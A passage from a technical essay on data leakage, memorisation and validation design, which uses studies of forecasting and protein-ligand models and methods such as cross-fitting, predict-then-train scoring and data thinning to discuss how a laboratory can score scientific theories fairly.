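so that β is the gap between windows of equal difficulty. It was still positive, at 2.6 to 3.2 nats, but uncertain. For the model with 46 million parameters, the 95% interval ran from −6.5 to 12.9 nats. The lower end is the largest advantage from membership that is compatible with the data, and it equals 4.8% of the average cross-entropy. Across the four models this limit is 4.8% to 5.2%. It rises to between 5.2% and 5.7% if nearby gauges, which record the same storms, count as one unit.

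The adjustment assumes that difficulty has a linear effect and that the groups do not differ in any other relevant way. As a second check, Yang and colleagues gave the same windows to five models from three other families, whose published lists of training data do not include these gauges. The first group was also harder for these models, by a similar margin, and the comparison puts an upper limit of 5.8% on the advantage. The study could reliably have detected only a true advantage of 11.5% or more, and the limit is lower because the measured gap happened to be in the opposite direction.

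For the model with 46 million parameters, a 5% effect would be 6.5 nats per window, enough to multiply the likelihood of a single 64-day record by about 640. The data show no sign of such an effect, but they do not rule it out.

The team also tried four membership scores, which use a model's loss on a window to guess whether the window was in the training data:

- the loss itself;
- the average loss on the 20% of tokens that the model found least likely;
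- the loss adjusted for difficulty;
- the loss relative to that of a model whose listed training data do not include the gauges.

All four scores ranked a random training window above a random outside window between 48% and 50% of the time, where chance is 50%. On a model that had been trained on planted copies 320 times, the same scores ranked the windows correctly at least 99% of the time.

The scores probably showed no effect in the released models because these records rarely appeared intact in training. Chronos trains on random excerpts, often blended with other series. Yang and colleagues estimate from the published training procedure that each day of these records appeared unblended in about 1.2 excerpts, and that a particular 576-day window had about a 1 in 551 chance of appearing whole.

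### How many exposures it takes

To find out when memorisation would become visible, the same team continued training six models on a small collection of rainfall windows. They inserted 180 windows into the collection, each between 1 and 32 times, and trained on it for ten passes, giving each window 10 to 320 exposures. They inserted some windows as exact copies and others only as near-duplicates, with a correlation of 0.99, or as blends with another window.

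Each combination of form and dose had ten windows. The team counted a combination as detected if at least four of its windows showed a larger improvement than 95% of the never-planted windows, or if its average improvement was clearly larger than theirs. The table gives the smallest number of exposures at which each form was detected.

| Model | Exact copies | Near-duplicates | Blends |
|---|---|---|---|
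| Chronos, 46 million parameters | 20 | none | none |
| Chronos, 709 million | 20 | none | none |
| TimesFM, 200 million | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| TimesFM, 500 million | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| Lag-Llama | 80 | none | 10 only |
| Moirai, small version | none | none | none |

The single result for blends in Lag-Llama did not recur at higher doses and may be due to chance. The team repeated the experiment and scored two of the models after every pass. Exact copies became detectable after 8 exposures in the larger Chronos model and after 9 in the smaller TimesFM. The team detected nothing after one exposure, but ten windows are too few to rule out a modest effect.

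Memorisation can grow quickly once it starts. In the smaller Chronos model, the extra improvement on exact copies rose from 2.2% of cross-entropy at 10 exposures to 17% at 20. Moirai showed no trace of memorisation even at 320 exposures, and neither a tenfold higher learning rate nor scoring it with TimesFM's loss function changed that.

The thresholds would probably be higher in ordinary pretraining. The planted copies made up 19% of the collection, and the models had no later training in which to forget them.

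### Direct and indirect leakage in forecasting models

Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, traced the data behind 22 published forecasting models. Of the 401 datasets they identified, only 6% had never been used to train or fine-tune any of the models.

One estimate of the effect of direct leakage comes from Aksu and colleagues, who compared the original Moirai, which had seen a small part of the test data, with a version trained on a corpus without it. The original's percentage error was lower by an average of 4 points for the small model, 13 for the middle one and 34 for the large one. I would not put much weight on these averages. Six pairs of values appear under two different datasets in the published table, apparently by mistake, and the averages include them twice. The two versions were also trained on different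 corpora, so the leak may not account for all of the difference. Yang and colleagues failed to make the small Moirai memorise anything, which adds to the doubt, although they could not run the test on the large one.

Meyer and colleagues also state that, in another team's benchmark, models trained on the test data had a squared error "47% - 184% lower" than the best models that were not. An error cannot be more than 100% lower, so they probably divided the difference by the smaller error. In that case, the other models' errors were 1.47 to 2.84 times as large, and the actual reduction was 32% to 65%. The figure compares different models, so it does not isolate the effect of leakage.

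They ran their own experiment on indirect leakage. They trained a small network on several hundred unrelated series and seven stock indices, then used it to forecast an eighth index, the S&P 500, through the crash of early 2020. In one version the data for the seven indices stopped in December 2019. In the other it continued through 2020, so the training data included the crash in other markets but not in the S&P 500. Including the 2020 data reduced the average error up to 1 May by about 12%, with an improvement in eight of ten runs. The two versions did equally well for the rest of the year.

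A paired t-test on the ten published pairs of errors gives a p-value of about 0.03. But all ten runs use the same crash and index, and a network trained on any crash may predict steeper falls. Meyer and colleagues also cite a test on public transport in Madrid, where almost all the training series were closely related to the target. Extending those related series into the test period cut the error by 43%.

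Whether a reworded record leaks seems to depend on the model. Schaeffer's models gained nothing on reworded problems, but *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports that training on semantic duplicates, which have the same content in different words, raises benchmark scores. Fine-tuning on duplicates also improved performance on questions from the same benchmark with no duplicate in training, so part of the gain comes from practice with that kind of question.

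### Why the findings differ

Much of the contrast is explained by how many times each model was trained on the leaked data and how much other training followed. CodeT5+ was trained on each leaked record ten times, at the very end of its training. Chronos was trained on each day of the rainfall records about once, usually as part of a different excerpt, and then on a great deal of other data. A single copy of MATH had a noticeable effect, but the leaked text was up to 0.2% of the corpus, compared with something like one window in ten million for a real forecasting corpus. The MATH figure also includes the benefit of knowing the format, whereas the rainfall comparison leaves out any such general benefit because both groups of gauges would share it.

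The datasets also differ in how much memorisation can reduce the loss. It can lower the loss on a record at most to zero, so the largest possible reduction is the loss a clean model would have had. This is about 1,000 nats for a MATH problem of average length, at the estimated floor of 3.594 nats per token. It is about 130 nats for a rainfall window, partly because 73% of days are dry and easy to predict, and only 0.22 nats for one of the laboratory's yes/no tests, under the good theory from the earlier example.

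A leak in the laboratory's data could therefore have a small effect on cross-entropy and still do damage. Suppose memorisation lowers those 0.22 nats by 5%, about the limit for the rain gauges. This corresponds to a weight of only 0.045 on the memorised outcome but removes 11% of the evidence each record provides.

The laboratory also has little reason to count on forgetting. If it trains an estimator from scratch on its 12,000 records, the network will probably go through them many times, with no new data in between. With 50 passes, a single leaked copy of a validation record gets 50 exposures, which is above the detection threshold for exact copies in four of the six forecasting models.

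If the laboratory instead fine-tunes an existing language model, that model may have largely forgotten any published assays it saw early in its training, but fine-tuning can bring them back. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) found that the gap between contaminated and clean models almost vanished after further training on fresh text. Post-training, the later stage that adapts a model to particular tasks, then inflated benchmark scores again by up to 4 points. With supervised fine-tuning, larger models benefited more from the leak. In Schaeffer and colleagues' heavily contaminated models, by contrast, fine-tuning on separate problems overwrote part of what the models had memorised. They point out that the two experiments introduced the leak at different stages of training, but nobody has yet tested whether that explains the difference.

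## Choosing what to split on

The laboratory can prevent most leakage before it trains anything, by deciding which records have to stay together. A well-known account of what goes wrong otherwise is *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science*, which the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan published in 2023 after collecting cases from 17 fields. They distinguish eight types of leakage, in three groups:

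- Researchers fail to keep training and test data apart. They have no test set, prepare both sets together, use both to select the model's inputs, or leave duplicates across the two.
- The model gets an input that gives the answer away, such as a prescription for blood-pressure drugs when the task is to predict high blood pressure.
- The test data do not represent the cases of scientific interest. They may be older than the training data, depend on them, or be a biased selection.

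A good choice of split deals with duplicates, dates and dependence. The other types need separate precautions.

### A first partition

1. List the ways in which two records can share information. In the laboratory, two assays may come from the same experiment, test the same compound on different days, or test compounds that differ by a single atom. One record may also be an average of several others.

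2. Choose the unit of splitting, the group of records that must go to one side as a whole. It should contain the links that could give away a validation outcome, but it cannot contain every link. If each experiment includes the same reference compound as a control, following that link joins all 300 experiments into one unit and leaves nothing to split. The laboratory can keep experiments as its units and leave the controls out of the check.

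3. Assign whole units at random. Theories A and B disagree only about acidic solutions, so the laboratory should draw separately from experiments with many acidic tests and experiments with few. Otherwise the validation side could end up with little that distinguishes the theories.

4. Remove near-duplicates across the boundary. It is usually better to delete them from the training side, because deleting them from the validation side would leave a check made up of unusual records. This has to happen before training, since deleting a record afterwards does not undo its influence.

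5. Seal the validation side before training any model. The laboratory fixes the list of records and moves the outcomes to a place that the training code and the developers cannot read. Any quantity used to prepare the data, such as the average for rescaling measurements, should come from the training side alone.

The second step depends on what the laboratory wants to claim. Splitting the data by experiment is enough to show that theory B predicts new experiments on familiar compounds. To show that B predicts results for new compounds, the laboratory also has to remove every training record of a compound that appears in validation.

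Keeping a fixed list matters because rerunning the same procedure can give a different split. According to the version notes for *GEMS* (2025), a dataset for predicting how strongly molecules bind to proteins, more accurate similarity scores slightly changed which records were in the training set. *IF-Split*, a tool for dividing protein structures, writes a lock file so that others can reproduce the exact split.

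### What it costs to hold out whole experiments

Suppose the laboratory ignores which experiment each record came from and picks a random 20% of its 12,000 records for validation. Each validation record comes from the same experiment as 39 others, and on average 31 of those are in the training set. The chance that a given validation record has no others from its experiment in the training set is practically zero.

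Suppose the variation in binding strength that a theory leaves unexplained has a variance of 1. Half of that variance comes from conditions shared by the whole experiment, such as the batch of protein, and half is particular to each record. The unexplained parts of two records from one experiment then have a correlation of 0.5. If an estimator has trained on 31 other records from the same experiment as a validation record, and can tell which experiment a record belongs to, it can work out the shared part almost exactly. Its expected squared error on the validation record is about 0.52, compared with 1 for a record from a new experiment. A random split therefore makes the error look about half as large as it would be on new experiments.

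Holding out 60 whole experiments stops this. The validation side still has 2,400 records, but they now carry less information, because 40 records from one experiment partly repeat one another. For *n* records in groups of *m*, with correlation ρ within a group and none between groups, the effective sample size is

*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) = 2,400 / (1 + 39 × 0.5) ≈ 117

The formula comes from the variance of an average. The average of *m* independent records, each with variance σ², has variance σ²/*m*. If each pair of records has correlation ρ, each record also contributes *m* − 1 covariances of ρσ², which multiplies the variance of the average by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. Here that factor is 20.5, so each experiment counts as about two independent records.

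This affects how confident the laboratory can be in a comparison. Suppose theory B's log-probability per record is higher than A's by 0.1 standard deviations on average. If the laboratory counts 2,400 independent records, the difference is almost five standard errors from zero, which looks conclusive. If it counts 117, the difference is about one standard error from zero, which is weak evidence at best.

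Testing more compounds in each experiment would barely help. With 80 assays in each of the 60 experiments, the effective sample size rises only from 117 to 119, and adding more assays can never raise it above 120. Holding out 120 experiments of the original size doubles it to 234 but leaves less data for training. Rotating which experiments are held out can recover some of that loss.

The correlation in the formula must be calculated for the quantity the check averages. If the check averages the difference between two theories' log-probabilities, and a bad batch of protein lowers both by the same amount, that effect cancels and the correlation may be well below 0.5. At a correlation of 0.1, the 2,400 records would be equivalent to 490 independent ones. The laboratory can estimate the correlation from experiments in the training set.

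### Other units

| Split by | What it stops | What it lets through | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | The same record on both sides | Siblings, duplicates under another name, repeat tests | Almost nothing |
| Experiment | Clues from a shared day, batch or instrument | The same or similar compounds in other experiments | A smaller effective sample |
| Source | Habits and errors particular to one laboratory or publisher | Other sources' accounts of the same facts | Few units, which may differ in subject |
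| Place | Clues from shared local conditions | Correlation across the border | Data discarded near the border; a harder test if regions differ |
| Time | Direct copies of later records | Old facts in new records; lasting similarities | Waiting for data; later data may differ for other reasons |
| Similarity | Close relatives, whatever their origin | Any link the similarity measure misses | Much computation and many discarded records |

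Splitting by place would suit rainfall records, for example, because gauges close together record the same storms. Storms can cross the border between the training and validation regions, so a strip of unused gauges has to separate the two. Splitting by source helps when a laboratory's instruments all read slightly high, since an estimator could learn that offset and look accurate on other records from the same laboratory.

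Database identifiers are a poor substitute for any of these units. *Revealing data leakage in protein interaction benchmarks* (2024) gives the example of ten database entries that describe the same interaction between an enzyme and its inhibitor, each with a single mutation. In random samples of about 50,000 protein interactions, splitting by interaction code led to 86% leakage on average. Splitting by database entry, which keeps all interactions in an entry together, still led to 65%.

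### Splitting by similarity: PDBbind CleanSplit

PDBbind is a database of about 19,000 structures of proteins with a small molecule, the ligand, bound to them, along with the measured strength of the binding. Many developers train models on it and test them on CASF, a separate benchmark whose 2016 version has 285 such complexes. Graber, Stockinger and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction*, found that 49% of the test complexes had a close relative in the training data. They counted a training complex as a close relative if it met three conditions:

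- The proteins have similar shapes, with a TM score above 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1.
- *T* + (1 − *d*) is above 0.8. *T* is the chemical similarity of the ligands, from 0 to 1, and *d* measures how far apart they lie once the proteins are aligned.
- The measured binding strengths differ by no more than a factor of ten.

The team deleted these relatives from the training data, along with complexes that had an almost identical ligand and a similar binding strength. This removed 711 of 18,623 training complexes. A second filter with stricter thresholds removed another 1,451 to thin out clusters of similar complexes within the training data. The resulting dataset is called PDBbind CleanSplit.

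They then retrained two published models. The typical error of Pafnucy, a neural network from 2018, rose from 1.046 to 1.484 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or from a factor of about 11 to a factor of about 30. The error of GenScore, a more recent model, rose much less, to 1.362. For comparison, they also tested a method with no model of binding, which averages the binding strengths of the five most similar training complexes. Its error was 1.517 with the original training data and 1.648 with CleanSplit.

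The smaller training set could also have made the models worse, and the team did not report a comparison with the same number of complexes removed at random. Their own model, GEMS, provides some evidence against this explanation. When they trained it on CleanSplit, its error fell from 1.483 to 1.367 on the 144 test complexes that had no close relatives to begin with, so the loss of data did no harm there.

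The third condition is a more serious problem, because it uses the test outcomes to decide what stays in training. Graber and colleagues wanted to keep pairs of similar complexes with very different binding strengths, since such pairs are informative. As a result, any relative of a test complex that meets the first two conditions and remains in training must differ from it in binding strength by more than a factor of ten. These relatives will mislead a model that relies on them, which may account for some of the rise in error.

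With the laboratory's yes/no outcomes, the same rule would delete every near-copy with the same outcome and keep those with the opposite one. It would also make the training data depend on the validation outcomes, which breaks the independence that the split likelihood ratio theorem requires. The laboratory should therefore define similarity by the inputs alone.

### PLINDER and the price of a strict split

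Durairaj, Adeshina and colleagues (2024) built *PLINDER*, a collection of 449,383 protein–ligand systems, and used part of it to compare three splits. They retrained DiffDock, which predicts where a ligand sits in a protein, on each split's training set.

The strictest split used the similarity of binding pockets. The team treated two systems as relatives if their pockets scored at least 50 out of 100 for structural similarity. They removed each test system's relatives from training, along with the relatives of those relatives. This removed 41,961 of 106,745 systems, or 39%. To limit this loss, they accepted only test systems with more than 2 and fewer than 400 such relatives. The test set therefore leaves out very common and very unusual pockets, and success on it may not carry over to either.

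The other two splits used a cut-off date in 2021 and a classification of proteins into families. The table shows how often DiffDock's first answer was within 2 ångströms of the correct position. PoseBusters is a separate benchmark of 308 systems, none of which was itself in any of the training sets.

| Split | Training systems | Own test set: similar pocket in training | Own test set: success | PoseBusters: similar pocket in training | PoseBusters: success |
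|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 76,950 | 96% | 45% | 88% | 48% |
| Protein family | 77,411 | 49% | 19% | 74% | 38% |
| Pocket similarity | 57,602 | 0% | 18% | 47% | 29% |

The drop from 45% to 18% is hard to interpret, because the test sets differ and the strictest split left a quarter less training data than the time split. The PoseBusters results for the time and family splits are easier to compare, since the test systems are the same and the training sets are almost equally large. Success fell by 10 percentage points when the training set had fewer similar pockets. The two training sets still differ in content, so leakage may not explain the whole drop.

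The family split leaked partly because the classification was incomplete. The team put systems without a known family into the validation and test sets, and many of these had the same pockets as training systems. A laboratory that finds records with no experiment number should not assume that each comes from a new experiment.

Even the pocket split removed only the kind of similarity it was designed to remove. In its test set, 37% of the systems still had a protein similar in sequence to one in training, and 58% had a similar ligand. Durairaj and colleagues accept this for DiffDock, which places a ligand in a given protein, but would not accept it for every task. *Leak Proof PDBBind* (2023) had earlier split PDBbind by protein sequence and ligand similarity, which cannot remove every kind of leakage. By the PLINDER team's measure, 87% of its test systems had a similar pocket in training.

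Every record in the invented laboratory concerns the same protein, so comparing proteins or pockets would not help split the records. To test the theories on new compounds, the laboratory should split the records by how similar their compounds are. A strict similarity threshold could leave only validation compounds so unusual that no theory based on the others would be expected to cover them. Reporting results at several thresholds would show whether a theory's success depends on similar compounds in the training set.

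### Splitting by time

A time split is the most reliable way to prevent direct leakage. If the developers finalized all training data in June, the data cannot include records of a test conducted in July. This holds even for a pretrained language model whose training data are secret, if its stated cut-off date is correct.

*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) used a time split to study how language models reason about a war. The conflict, in the Middle East, escalated in late February 2026, after the training cut-offs of the models tested. The researchers wrote 42 questions with checkable answers about 11 moments in the conflict, and for each moment gave the models only news published up to then. This restriction was necessary because a time split keeps later information out of a model's training data, but not out of its input.

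The relevant date for a time split is when the outcome came into existence. A database entry from July may describe a measurement from 2015 that appeared in other records years ago. A new record can also closely resemble an old one, as the 96% in the PLINDER table shows. In the laboratory, a time split would hold out the last 60 experiments, but these may test many of the same compounds as the first 240.

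Later data can also differ for reasons unrelated to leakage. Chemists choose new compounds based on earlier results, replace instruments and move on to harder questions. Later data can also be easier to predict, as the rainfall after the Chronos models' release was. A difference in scores between old and new records therefore does not measure leakage.

Reversing a chronological split can rule out the explanation that accuracy fell only because newer data is harder. *Examining the Limitations of Computational Rumor Detection Models Trained on Static Datasets* (2023) tested models that classify rumours on social media, first training on older posts and testing on newer ones, then the reverse. On one dataset, the best model's accuracy was at least 39.4% lower in both directions than with a random split. If newer posts were simply harder, the reversed split should not have shown such a fall.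 The two periods could still differ in ways that lower accuracy in both directions, such as the topics people discussed.

The laboratory can learn more by holding out both the last 30 experiments and 30 chosen at random from the earlier ones. If the estimator does equally well on both groups, neither drift nor leakage is likely to be large, unless they cancel out. If it does worse on the late experiments, the laboratory has to look for drift and for links between the earlier experiments. However, each group has an effective sample size of only about 59.

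### One event in many texts

A corpus of text needs a different unit. The Predictor of Bengio and colleagues learns from two kinds of contextualized statements. A factual observation records something like a direct measurement. A communication act records that someone made a claim, along with the source, venue and date. Suppose the laboratory measures that compound 212 binds in acid, and a preprint, a press release and a review article all report it. The corpus then has at least four records of one result, but their wording and metadata differ, so a search for identical records would not match any of them.

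The design strongly links these records because, when a query involves a communication act that asserts a claim, the Explainer must include the truth of that claim among its latent statements. The Predictor can therefore learn about the claim itself from each report. If the press release is in the training set and the measurement is in the validation set, the Predictor may already have learned the answer.

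The data should therefore be split by event, keeping each measurement together with every record that reports it. *Probing Spurious Correlations in Popular Event-Based Rumor Detection Benchmarks* (Wu and Hooi, 2022) describes a dataset of 1,490 Twitter posts, 80 of which were about the death of the actor Paul Walker. All 80 were labeled "true", and 78 contained his name. If such posts are split at random, a model can label most of the held-out ones correctly just by learning that the name goes with the label.

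Wu and Hooi tested eight existing methods on three datasets, first with a random split that put posts from the same event on both sides of the split, then with whole events held out. On a second Twitter dataset, accuracy fell from 73–90% to 29–44%, where guessing would give about 25%. Part of this fall occurred because rumours about unfamiliar events are harder to judge, which the random split had also concealed.

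Splitting by event also has limits. The third dataset covers only nine events, and five of them account for 96% of the posts, so any test set contains very few independent cases. The first two datasets combine posts from several sources, and in the second, every post from one source was "true" and spread unusually fast. A model could learn that pattern and apply it to new events from the same source.

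For a corpus of contextualized statements, the laboratory could proceed as follows:

1. Attach each record to the event or events it concerns. Matching names, dates and quantities will find more of the links than matching wording. As Li, Li and Zhou point out, paraphrases and translations can get past the usual filters for test material.
2. Assign each event to one side, with all its records.
3. Divide documents that cover several events into separate statements where possible. A general statement such as "most bulky compounds bind in acid" cannot be divided, so it should stay out of training if it draws on any validation event.
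4. Use the dates to avoid deleting too much. A text written before the measurement cannot report its outcome and can stay in training, even if it discusses the same compound. For a web page, the safe date is that of the saved copy, because someone may have edited the page since it first appeared.

The effective sample size should also count events. If 50 reports of one measurement are all in the validation set and their scores have a correlation of 0.9, they count as 50 / (1 + 49 × 0.9), or about 1.1 independent records, so the laboratory loses almost no information by scoring only the measurement.

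## Scoring all the data with estimators that have not seen it

A fixed validation set can take up most of a small dataset. Suppose two theories differ by 0.1 standard deviations per record, and the laboratory wants that difference to be at least two standard errors from zero. It then needs the equivalent of 400 independent records. If records within an experiment have a correlation of 0.5, each experiment counts as about two independent records, so the laboratory would have to set aside 205 of its 300 experiments. If the correlation is 0.1, 49 experiments are enough, and a fixed set is the simplest choice.

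If the laboratory can't spare the data for a fixed validation set, it can still train on a record and score it fairly. Cross-fitting trains several estimators, each on data that leaves out a different part, and scores each part with the estimator that did not see it. Predict-then-train scores each batch just before the estimator trains on it. Data thinning splits each measurement into parts, so that one can be used for training and another for scoring.

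### Cross-fitting

The name comes from econometrics. In *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters* (2016), Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues estimated a single number, such as the effect of a treatment, using machine-learning models to account for everything else that influences the outcome. Training those models on the same records used for the estimate biased it. To show how little overfitting is needed to cause this bias, they constructed a model whose predictions are correct except for a small shift towards each training outcome. With 10,000 records the shift might be 2.5% of the distance to the outcome. The shift shrinks as data accumulate, but the bias still grows relative to the standard error. They then trained the model on one half of the data, computed the estimate on the other half, swapped the halves and averaged the two results. This removed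 the bias in their simulation.

The laboratory can apply the same idea with five groups:

1. Divide the 300 experiments at random into five groups of 60, keeping each experiment whole.
2. Train five estimators from scratch, each on four of the groups (240 experiments).
3. Score each group under every theory, using only the estimator that did not train on that group.
4. Add up each theory's log-likelihoods over the five groups and compare the totals.

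Each estimator scores only outcomes that have not influenced it, so memorised outcomes cannot hide the difference between two theories. All 300 experiments contribute to the comparison and are equivalent to 585 independent records, so a difference of 0.1 standard deviations is about 2.4 standard errors from zero. The true precision is somewhat lower, because any two estimators share 180 of their 240 training experiments and therefore some of their errors.

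The totals from step 4 are useful for ranking theories, but the threshold of 20 does not apply to them. Wasserman and colleagues show that the split likelihood ratio theorem holds for the average of the likelihood ratios when two halves swap roles, and the same proof works for five groups. Adding log ratios, as in step 4, multiplies the ratios instead, and the theorem does not cover their product. In the earlier example with normal noise, with one fitted mean and two equal halves, the expected product is infinite.

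Five runs on 240 experiments take as much computation as four runs on all 300. Each estimator is also slightly worse than one trained on all the data. Chernozhukov and colleagues found that four or five groups worked better than two, probably because with two groups each model trains on only half the data. A simple mistake is to score every record with the average of the five estimators, since four of them have trained on any given record.

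### Theories fitted to all the data

Cross-fitting ensures that no estimator scores records it was trained on, but the theories may still have been fitted to those records. Suppose the theory generator read all 300 experiments before it proposed theory B, and that each of the five estimators returns the exact likelihood. The total over the five groups is then B's likelihood on all 300 experiments, the same data the generator fitted B to. B therefore keeps any advantage it gained by fitting noise, such as the 8 nats from 16 extra coefficients in the earlier example.

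The damage is greater when the evidence is less clear. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, simulated an analyst who picks the best-looking of several candidates and then uses the same data to put a 90% confidence interval around its true value. When the candidates did not really differ, the interval contained the true value in only 0.85% of 2,000 simulated datasets. When one candidate was clearly the best, the figure was 89%, close to the intended 90%.

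Correcting for the number of candidates is not always enough. In another of their simulations, with one truly superior candidate, corrected intervals contained the true value 98% of the time overall, but only 81% when the wrong candidate was selected. More exact corrections exist, but they need a mathematical description of how the analyst made the selection, which nobody has for a neural theory generator.

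Synthetic records can also cause leakage. In the 2025 Scientist AI design, a generator makes synthetic records for training the estimator. If the generator had access to the first group of experiments, those records can carry information about the group's outcomes into the estimator that will later score it. The laboratory should leave synthetic records out of the cross-fitted estimators' training data, or run a separate generator for each group.

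To check the theories themselves, it needs a block of data that neither model has seen:

1. Withhold 60 experiments before either model reads any data.
2. Cross-fit on the other 240, in five groups of 48, and use the totals to rank the theories.
3. Fix a short list of theories and train one final estimator on all 240.
4. Score the 60 withheld experiments with that estimator, and do not revise the theories afterwards.

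This brings back the fixed validation set and its limited precision. Cross-fitting saves data when the laboratory ranks theories or measures the estimator's errors, but it does not replace the final check. Rerunning both the generator and the estimator for each group would remove the need for a withheld block, but it would produce five different sets of theories. The result would measure how well the system finds theories but would not check any particular theory.

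### Predict-then-train

The statistician A. P. Dawid developed this approach in 1984 and called it prequential, from "predictive" and "sequential". *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) describes the basic cycle: predict the next outcome from all the previous ones, record the score, and only then update the model. In the laboratory, batches of 20 experiments keep the number of updates manageable:

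1. Sort the 300 experiments by date and divide them into 15 batches of 20.
2. Train the estimator on the first batch.
3. Fix the list of theories, letting the generator read only the batches already used for training.
4. Score the next batch under each theory and save the scores.
5. Add that batch to the training data, train again, and return to step 3 until no batches remain.

This method scores 280 of the 300 experiments before the estimator trains on them. Unlike in cross-validation, later data never help to predict earlier data, as *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* points out.

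If the generator keeps to the same schedule, the scores are also a fair test of the theories, and no separate block is necessary. Only batches that come after the generator proposes a theory count as a check on it. If theory B first appears after the eighth batch, those are the last seven batches, or 140 experiments. The earlier batches don't count because the generator had already seen them when it proposed B. They are easy to include by mistake, since the estimators for those batches are still available and had not trained on them.

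The split likelihood ratio guarantee is also stronger here than in cross-fitting. The rival theory is fixed given everything up to a certain date, so its likelihood ratio on the next batch has an expected value of at most 1. The product of the ratios from successive batches also has an expected value of at most 1. As before, an estimator that underestimates the true theory's likelihood weakens the guarantee.

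The main drawback is repeated training. The exact method would need a new model for every record, so *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) trains a new, randomly initialised model for each block instead. For the laboratory, this means 14 runs that process 2,100 experiments in total, as many as seven runs on the full dataset. Five batches of 60 would need only four runs, equivalent to two on the full dataset, but would score 240 experiments instead of 280.

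Continuing to train the same network takes even less compute. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) notes that the loss on a batch just before training on it is in effect an estimate of the test loss, so the loss curve of an existing training run already contains the scores. This is true only of the first pass through the data. If the laboratory makes 50 passes, the losses from the other 49 come from records the network has already trained on.

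Early scores are also a problem, because the estimator that scores the second batch has trained on just 20 experiments. If it handles theory B badly at that stage, the poor scores stay in B's total. Fong and Holmes (2019), in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, note that when scoring starts with the first record, a tenth of the scores come from predictions based on average on less than 5% of the data. They suggest using the first part of the data, perhaps 10% or 50%, only for training. The laboratory could train on the first 100 experiments and score the other 200.

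### The marginal likelihood and the Bayesian objection

Predict-then-train has an exact counterpart in Bayesian statistics. Suppose a theory leaves a quantity θ open, such as the share of compounds that fit the pocket, and treats the results as independent once θ is known. The theory's marginal likelihood is the probability of the data averaged over the prior for θ, written π(θ). For two results,

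p(*y*₁, *y*₂) = ∫ p(*y*₁ | θ) p(*y*₂ | θ) π(θ) dθ

Multiplying and dividing by p(*y*₁) gives

p(*y*₁, *y*₂) = p(*y*₁) × ∫ p(*y*₂ | θ) [ p(*y*₁ | θ) π(θ) / p(*y*₁) ] dθ

By Bayes' rule, the expression in square brackets is the posterior for θ after the first result. The integral is therefore the probability that someone who knew only *y*₁ would give to *y*₂. Repeating this step for *n* results and taking logarithms gives

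log p(*y*₁, …, *y*ₙ) = Σ log p(*y*ᵢ | *y*₁, …, *y*ᵢ₋₁)

The log marginal likelihood is thus the sum of one-step-ahead log predictions. For example, suppose every value of θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely beforehand, and three tests give two bindings and then a failure. The predicted probabilities of these outcomes are 1/2, 2/3 and 1/4, whose product is 1/12. Averaging θ²(1 − θ) over the prior also gives 1/12. If the failure comes first, the probabilities are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2, and their product is the same. Fong and Holmes prove more generally that the log marginal likelihood equals the sum of the average cross-validation scores for held-out sets of every size, from one record to all *n*.

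This supports a serious objection to separating data at all. The marginal likelihood already measures how well a theory predicts records it has not yet used, so an exact Bayesian needs no held-out data. This holds even for theories found by searching the data, provided the prior is independent of the data, as one based on description length is.

The objection is correct for exact likelihoods but not for those estimated by a trained network. The probability the network assigns to *y*₃ given *y*₁ and *y*₂ depends on its parameters as well as its input. If all three outcomes were in the training data, the parameters already carry information about *y*₃, even when *y*₃ is left out of the input. A network that has memorised the three results might give each a probability of 0.99, for a total log-likelihood of −0.03 nats, when the correct total is ln(1/12), or −2.48.

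Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) study this discrepancy in trained networks in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*. They add up a network's losses under predict-then-train, subtract the final network's loss on the same data, and call the difference the regret. A network that reproduces its training labels almost perfectly has a final loss near zero, so nearly all of its predict-then-train loss is regret. On two standard labelled image datasets, the regret correlated at 0.9 or higher with the gap between the networks' performance on training data and on new data. A laboratory that used the final network's loss in place of the marginal likelihood would leave out all of the regret.

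An estimator trained only on simulated results from each theory would avoid the main problem the objection raises, because no real outcome would have influenced its parameters. Its approximation errors could still favour one theory, though, and the laboratory would need real records to detect those errors.

Exact likelihoods also have weaknesses. Fong and Holmes generated 100 points from a straight line with noise and compared a constant, a line and a curve. With a very vague prior on the slope, the marginal likelihood favoured the constant over the true line by 2.0 nats, because the line's first predictions were poor. When a tenth of the data was used only to fit the models and was not scored, the line won by 2.9 nats. *Better together?* (2017) adds that if a model is wrong for every value of θ, predictions made without learning from the data can score better than predictions made after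 learning from it, even with unlimited data.

### Dividing a single observation

Sometimes one record is too important to put on either side of a split, such as the only measurement of an unusual compound. Data thinning divides the measurement itself into a part for training and a part for checking. Neufeld, Dharamshi and colleagues (2023), in *Data thinning for convolution-closed distributions*, give recipes for several kinds of data. For a binding strength with normally distributed error, the steps are:

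1. Find the variance of the error, σ², from other data, such as repeated measurements of a reference compound.
2. Choose the fraction ε of the information that should go to training.
3. Multiply the measurement by ε and add random noise with mean zero and variance ε(1 − ε)σ². The result is the training part.
4. Subtract the training part from the original measurement to get the check part.

For a measurement of 6.2 with σ² = 1 and ε = 0.5, a random draw of 0.3 gives a training part of 3.4 and a check part of 2.8. Each part estimates half the true strength, so doubling them gives estimates of 6.8 and 5.6 for the full strength. The original measurement error shifts both parts in the same direction, which adds ε(1 − ε)σ² to their covariance, while the added noise shifts them in opposite directions, which subtracts the same amount. The covariance is therefore zero, and because the parts are jointly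 normal, they are independent.

The cancellation depends on knowing σ². If the true variance is 1 but the laboratory uses 0.5, the two parts have a correlation of one third, and an estimator that fits noise in the training part will look better than it is on the check part. If the laboratory uses 2, the correlation is minus one third and the estimator will look worse than it is.

One can thin a Poisson count, such as the number of photons a detector registers, without knowing anything else, by randomly assigning each photon to one of two parts. To thin a total of yes/no results, one has to know the number of trials. *Compound Estimation for Binomials* (2025) uses this method to divide the number of students at a school who pass a test when only the total is available.

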